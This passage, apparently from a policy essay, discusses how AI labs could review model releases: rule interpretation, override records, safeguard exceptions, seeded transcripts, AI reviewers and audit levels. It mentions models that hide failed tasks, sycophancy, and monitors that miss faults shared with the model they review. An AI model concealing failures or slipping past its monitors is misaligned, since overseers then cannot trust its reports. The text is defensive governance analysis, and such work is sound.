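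Someone also has to decide what an unclear rule means. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, proposes changes to it and approves decisions to deploy models. One person with all these duties can interpret a rule quickly and with full knowledge of the model, but is also under pressure to choose the reading that lets the launch go ahead.

A lab would do better to have ambiguous rules interpreted by a lawyer or auditor with no part in the release, who answers in writing before anyone sees the test results. The stricter reading would apply until the answer arrives, which would give teams a reason to ask early. OpenAI could have settled what "in conjunction with" meant months before it had a model whose release depended on the answer. The evidence for this arrangement is a handful of disputes, all of which might have arisen anyway, but a prompt written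 ruling takes little effort.

### Records that someone will read

An executive who overrides the reviewers should write down which advice they are rejecting and why, and send this to the board before the launch. The file must keep the reviewers' original advice. Otherwise an executive can persuade them to withdraw an objection, and the record will show agreement. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives some first-hand support for requiring written reasons. He says that when staff at Anthropic considered exemptions from its classifiers, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, but did not rule them out. His account covers only exemptions at one company, and he helped to write the report.

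When an exception expires, software should automatically turn the safeguard back on unless someone has renewed the exception. The board should see how many exceptions are open and how old they are. Expiry dates don't catch safeguards that are off by mistake, so the lab also needs to compare the safeguards that should be running with those that are, every day.

Seeded tests can show whether reviewers read the evidence. An auditor could mix a few altered transcripts, in which a model conceals a failed test, with the real ones and remove them before anyone makes a decision. The experimental evidence concerns people looking for objects in pictures, so the lab would have to test whether feedback from these exercises makes its own reviewers more attentive.

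A seeded test can't find a review that never happened, so the lab also depends on its logs and on employees who speak up, as one did about the test in India. Anthropic now shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and says that non-disparagement clauses won't prevent staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Wider access increases the chance that somebody will notice a false statement, but also the chance of a leak. Nobody has shown how many more problems employees report under such rules.

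### An update on its way to everyone

In a hypothetical example, a lab wants to fine-tune a released model (train it further on a narrower dataset) so that it can finish longer coding tasks. The team will offer the update to staff first, then to 40 partner companies, then to everyone.

Before training begins, the planned change to the weights triggers a review. The head of review assigns two reviewers, neither of whom the team chose. Because the team plans to train partly on users' ratings, the reviewers ask for tests of sycophancy and honesty. The current model hides failures in 2% of tasks. The reviewers and the team agree in writing that if the new model's rate is above 4%, the launch will stop and customers will keep the current model.

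**Staff.** When training ends, the gate prevents the servers from loading the new version. In quick tests, it finishes 65% of long tasks, up from 50%, and its biology scores haven't changed. Reviewers therefore keep the biology review short and spend their time on honesty and unauthorised actions. They let staff use the model with full monitoring but without access to live systems. An auditor plants three altered transcripts, and the reviewers catch two. They discuss the one they missed and reread similar transcripts.

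Releasing the model to partners gives new people access, so the review trigger applies again. The product manager argues that a release to 40 companies under contract isn't public, so it needs no published analysis. The lawyer who interprets the rules disagrees and records why. One partner wants to attack its own systems with the cybersecurity classifier turned off. It gets an exception that covers only its account and ends after 30 days.

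The reviewers have had their full week with the final version, which hid a failure in 40 of 1,140 tasks (3.5%). This is below the agreed limit but well above the old model's 2%, so the reviewers advise two more weeks of training. The chief executive can still launch, but must first explain to the board why an earlier launch is worth the extra concealed failures. An engineer who knows that the team ran the honesty test five times and filed the best result can report this to someone outside the team.

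If the model launches, an outside auditor can repeat some of the tests and check that the version on the servers is the one the reviewers signed. The lab also keeps the original 2% as a reference for the next update.

### What if the review becomes too heavy?

If a lab adopted every feature at full strength, its teams would have good reason to avoid review. Karnofsky warns that when people consider a safeguard unreasonable, they may work hard to comply with its wording while ignoring its purpose. If waiting times rise, the lab should hire more reviewers or remove questions that never change a decision.

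Severe consequences create a different problem by pressuring reviewers to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's remedy was to separate risk assessment from the promise to pause, which he expects to make the new Risk Reports more honest. GovAI also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't keep, but it points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Removing the consequence may make findings more honest, but it may also give the company less reason to act on them.

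Demanding rules can also get results. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to *jailbreaks*, tricks that get round a model's safeguards. He thinks this target worked because it was ambitious but achievable, while later targets would have required security that the company couldn't reach in time without a long pause.

Smaller steps could keep some of that force. An early threshold might require only more monitoring and an outside test, so reviewers could declare it crossed on modest evidence. Stronger evidence would lead to restrictions on access, and a pause would come last. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure and carry lighter requirements. One group should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a different group should decide how to respond.

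### Reviewing four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. If a single team had spent three weeks reviewing each one, the reviews would have taken 12 weeks. A lab with that schedule needs nearly twice as many reviewers, shorter reviews or fewer releases.

Closely related models can share some tests, but the lab has to show that they are similar in the ways that matter. A model that answers faster might need few new tests, but one that works alone for much longer needs most of them, even if its name is almost the same as its predecessor's. The lab could also treat review capacity as a limit on its schedule, like computing power, so that teams know months ahead which weeks their reviewers are free. The lab would lose some launches this way, while rivals are only months behind.

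AI can do much of the reading. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. An AI reviewer could read 1,140 transcripts in far less than a week and apply the same questions to every one.

How much protection an AI reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as human reviewers. Suppose people miss 30% of serious faults and the AI misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 6% of faults get past both, but if the AI misses only faults that people also miss, 20% do. The danger is greatest when the AI reviewer is a copy of the model under review, or closely related to it, because it may not flag behaviour that the two share.

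Using an AI reviewer from another developer should help, although models trained in similar ways may still share some faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reviewer passed. If 1% of those transcripts contained a serious fault that a person would recognise, someone who read 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A person still has to sign the approval, but the signature adds little if that person has read only the AI's summary.

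### Auditors who check the reviewers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that labs should have a team that examines their risk management and reports directly to the board. These internal auditors would tell the board how far to trust the reviewers who assess a model's dangers, but wouldn't approve models themselves. They could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people follow the safety framework or only appear to. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could go to them, since they don't answer to management but can keep secrets inside the company.

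Internal audit is common in other industries, where research associates it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is mostly correlational, and well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for auditors. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit team, based on public information. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also recommends independent checks, warning that without them risk management can become "purely performative".

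Independent auditors may not understand the models well enough to challenge the people who build them. Schuett found few candidates with experience in both AI and internal audit, and recommends hiring from each field and training people in the other. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says existing federal watchdogs are unlikely to have the technical expertise to oversee a hypothetical government project to build highly general AI, and proposes a specialised team. But auditors who know less than the researchers can still check whether a test took place, whether the team reported every result and whether a second tester gets the same answer.

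Internal auditors can also slow things down or fall under management's influence. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. In his earlier *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he acknowledges that auditors in other industries have a reputation for intervening too late and siding with managers, but argues that these faults aren't inherent in internal audit. That is fair, but a lab would need a reason to expect better from its own auditors. Giving the board control over the auditors' jobs and letting the auditors examine a review before the launch would both help.

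### What could outsiders verify?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of outside audit. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 for weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
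| 2 | $1 million or more for several months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

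They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 2 is the first level that would properly test this design. In their example of a level 2 conclusion, auditors repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release gate. In the earlier hypothetical launch, where each day of delay cost $200,000, a $1 million audit would cost as much as five days of delay.

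Timing is a harder problem than money. An audit may take months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would audit things that change slowly, such as safety culture and release gates, once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the systems that change fastest. An auditor who already knows how the release gate works would have less to learn when a new model arrives.

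Auditors' incentives matter as much as those of internal reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor, but only from level 3 up. The Gujarat trial is a reason to consider independent payment at lower levels too.

The White House accord of September 2026 adopts part of this structure. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that an outside auditor will assess whether each company's controls work, and a board committee will evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies aim to hold a committee meeting on compliance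 by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a congressional discussion draft from June, has a part on independent verification and whistleblower protection.

### Is it worth auditing weak rules?

Gallagher objects that auditing achieves little if the standards are hollow. He argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of the compliance document it wrote for California's SB 53, because it designed the document to make such an audit easy to pass. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

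Anthropic's history partly supports Ball. In 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and because it had found that particular methods could become outdated. But flexible rules let a company decide what a rule means after seeing the result, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, and proposes a model from accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit body writes the accounting rules that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. No such institution existed when Gallagher wrote.

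Some rules would outlast any particular benchmark, which may be useless within a year. Before testing a model, a lab can always record which score would stop the launch, how many attempts count and who decides if the result is unclear. Auditors could hold every lab to that and still let it replace a test, provided it does so before seeing the new model's results. They would still have to judge whether the lab had chosen a revealing test and a strict enough limit. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, rather than only confirm that a company met the ones it chose.
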